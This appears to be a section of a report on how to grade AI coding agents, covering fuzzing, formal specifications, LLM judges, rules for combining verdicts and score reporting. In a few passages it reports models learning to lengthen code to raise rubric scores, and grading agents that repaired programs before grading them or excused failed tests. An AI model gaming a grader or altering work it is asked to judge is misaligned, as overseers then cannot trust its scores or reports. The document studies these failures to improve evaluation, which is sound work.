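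The choice of inputs still matters. Numbers drawn from a wide range almost never repeat, but about 43 percent of valid lists of five numbers between 1 and 5 repeat the largest. The generator must also leave out lists such as [7, 7], for which the task defines no answer, or the test may reject correct programs.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two systems that use language models to write property-based tests. The researchers ran both systems on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. Some of the unconfirmed reports may also describe real bugs, but a grader that failed a program whenever a model-written property test failed would probably reject some correct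 work.

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checking for crashes and hangs, so it needs no expected outputs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux tools, such as grep and make, from their manuals. The researchers then fuzzed both the new versions and the human-written ones. The AI-written tools were usually at least as reliable, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

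A program that accepts every input and prints nothing would also pass fuzzing, so fuzzing can't replace tests of the output. It is most useful for security repairs, where the usual check is that a known attack works before the patch and fails after it. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a developer's patch that passed this check without fixing the flaw. The patch changed the format of the inputs the fuzzer produced, so the known attack no longer worked.

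### Proof against a written specification

A formal proof can cover every input. *AlgoVeri* (2026) lists three required parts: the program, a *specification* that defines correct behaviour in a formal language, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Software then checks the proof.

Language models have become much better at writing programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on this. In the language Dafny, 82 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. On CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks that also require the model to write the specification, the best system originally completed one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, report agents that completed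 up to 59.

Getting the specification right is the harder problem. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that 16 of 188 reference specifications in another benchmark, *VERINA* (2025), did not match the intended behaviour. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak.

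Ordinary tests can catch errors that a formal proof misses. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent-written version of FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme, in which one function always stored two bits per number, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest setting. The specification contained the same mistake, so the proof that the code matched it succeeded. Tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

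*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied formal proof to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the box around the drawing to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers made assumptions about how unchanged functions behave and checked them with random inputs.

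Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the tasks. Language models then looked for inputs on which its passing patches behaved differently from the human patches, and its patches passed this audit on only 58.2 percent of the tasks. The audit therefore overturned 31.5 percent of the passing patches, close to PatchDiff's 29.6 percent. Ma and colleagues give this share as 26.8 percent, but that figure is the drop as a share of all tasks. As with PatchDiff, some of the differences may be acceptable.

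When the agent was given the correct specification, it passed the tests on 94.0 to 96.2 percent of the tasks, depending on the verification software. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of agent-written specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed left out part of the required behaviour.

Even with a correct specification, the method has limits. The proof applies to a translation of the agent's patch, and language models judge whether the two make the same change. Ma and colleagues derived their specifications partly from the human fixes, which don't exist for new work. Such specifications also can't express some changes. The method worked for 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and most of the other 24 only involved renaming or moving code.

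### Rubrics, interactive judges and experts

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible, so the Qwen Team tried grading such work with a rubric averaging 26 items per task. A language model scored each item from the page's code and screenshots. On 671 tasks, the resulting ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the rubric scores matched human judgments in only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. As with text matching, a score that ranks systems well may be unreliable for single pieces of work.

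The rubric judge was also easy to exploit, since models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team therefore built an interactive judge. One model plans a list of clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out and records what happens, and a second model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. Models trained with this judge scored higher, and their code did not keep getting longer. However, the judge plans all its actions in advance, so it can't investigate anything unexpected.

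To grade whole programs, the team used an agent that writes and runs its own checks. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs on 67 percent of tasks, up from 58 percent, but a still longer list of rules lowered the figure to 60 percent. The team counted the program that passed the most existing tests as the best, so this experiment can't show whether the agent detects faults that those tests miss.

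Users are another source of grades. The team analysed 125,528 coding sessions at its company and classified the engineers' replies to the assistant. After the opening request, 20.0 percent of replies were negative, 3.5 percent were positive and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2 to 59.8 percent. But a user who doesn't complain may have missed a fault.

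Experts can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a test or a rubric. Developers also check LLM judges against experts' judgments, although experts don't always agree, as METR's review of human patches showed. In 74 percent of cases in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgments matched the types of flaw that the AI reviewers had identified. In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic treats disagreement as a sign of a bad task, because two experts should be able to reach the same verdict independently.

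### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose a grader uses both tests and an LLM judge. If work must pass both, the judge can overturn only the tests' passes. If passing either is enough, it can overturn only their failures. If the judge can overturn both, its verdict always decides the grade, so the tests have no effect.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two checks' false-pass rates, and g₁ and g₂ their false-fail rates. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

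both required: f = f₁f₂ and g = g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂

either enough: f = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ and g = g₁g₂

Requiring an attempt to pass both the tests and the judge reduces false passes but adds false fails. Accepting an attempt that passes either one does the opposite. In an example with 1,000 attempts, 600 are correct. The tests accept 20 percent of the wrong attempts, and the judge accepts 30 percent. Each rejects 10 percent of the correct ones.

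| Rule | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Score | Accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 540 | 80 | 62.0% | 13% |
| Both required | 486 | 24 | 51.0% | 5% |
| Either enough | 594 | 176 | 77.0% | 23% |
| Expert decides when they disagree | 594 | 24 | 61.8% | 4% |

The last rule is the most accurate, but it requires 260 expert reviews, and the table assumes that the expert is always right. Accepting only work that passes both checks lets through fewer errors, which is useful for choosing training data, but it understates the agent's success rate by 9 points.

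The independence assumption means that the judge is no more likely to accept a wrong attempt if the tests accepted it, and no more likely to reject a correct attempt if the tests rejected it. In practice, both checks may miss the same subtle mistake. If their errors on wrong attempts had a correlation of 0.5, requiring attempts to pass both would let through about 61 wrong ones instead of 24. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that a newly generated test can be based on the same misunderstanding as the faulty patch. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as a different model or an independently written specification.

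These formulas apply when both checks measure the same thing. If a customer-service agent must both issue the right refund and describe it truthfully, the grader should require both, because a truthful message doesn't make up for a wrong refund. A weighted average can let a high score for manners outweigh a failed database check. Anthropic lists weighted scoring, requiring every check, and a mixture of the two as options. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, which is informative if reported separately from the share of tasks fully completed.

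Whoever does the second check should also have to supply evidence. An input that makes a program fail is a good reason to overturn a pass, because anyone can rerun the program on it. A reviewer who overturns a failure should be able to point to a requirement that the test checks but the task never stated. A judge's unsupported opinion is weaker evidence for overturning either result.

Anthropic recommends automatic checks wherever possible, LLM judges where the task needs more flexibility, and occasional human review. It also advises grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took. The Qwen Team's monitor grades the steps, but only by prohibiting certain actions. This is a sensible compromise, provided the task's instructions state what is forbidden.

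### Choosing graders and reporting results

The table suggests a combination for each kind of task.

| Task | Main grader | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problem | Hidden tests | Property-based tests |
| Repair of existing software | Tests of the fix and of existing behaviour | Monitoring for shortcuts, expert review of a sample |
| Security repair | Known attack and ordinary tests | Fuzzing |
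| Algorithm with an exact standard | Formal proof | Tests with known answers, expert review of the specification |
| Customer service | Check of the final database | Rules for the action log, a judge for the messages |
| Website or app | Tests that operate it in a browser | Interactive judge, human ratings of its appearance |
| Research report | Expert grading, or a rubric checked against experts | Exact checks of facts, checks that sources support the claims |

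Whatever the combination, readers need certain information to interpret the score:

- **Runs and intervals.** A report should give the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and a confidence interval. An agent that solves 350 of 500 tasks in one run scores 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 66 to 74 percent. Ten runs on the same tasks do not amount to 5,000 independent tasks.
- **An audit of passes and failures.** Someone should review a random sample of each, and the report should count undecided cases separately. A sample of only suspicious cases can't give an overall error rate.
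- **What the agent could see.** This includes visible tests, feedback from hidden ones, the project's history and the internet. The report should also say whether the agent could reach the grader and whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended.
- **How the grader decided.** The report should name the source of the expected answers, the rule for combining checks, and the treatment of crashes, time limits and skipped tests. If a language model wrote the tests or judged the work, readers need to know which one.

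An audit also allows a correction to the score. If s is the score, w the share of passes that are wrong and v the share of failures that are correct, then

corrected score = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)v

Suppose an agent scores 70 percent, and reviewers find 8 wrong attempts among 100 randomly chosen passes and 10 correct ones among 100 randomly chosen failures. The corrected score is 67.4 percent. Because reviewers checked only 100 passes, the true share of wrong passes could be from about 4 to 15 percent.

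Failures deserve as much attention as passes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark where agents reproduce published research. One check rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95 percent.
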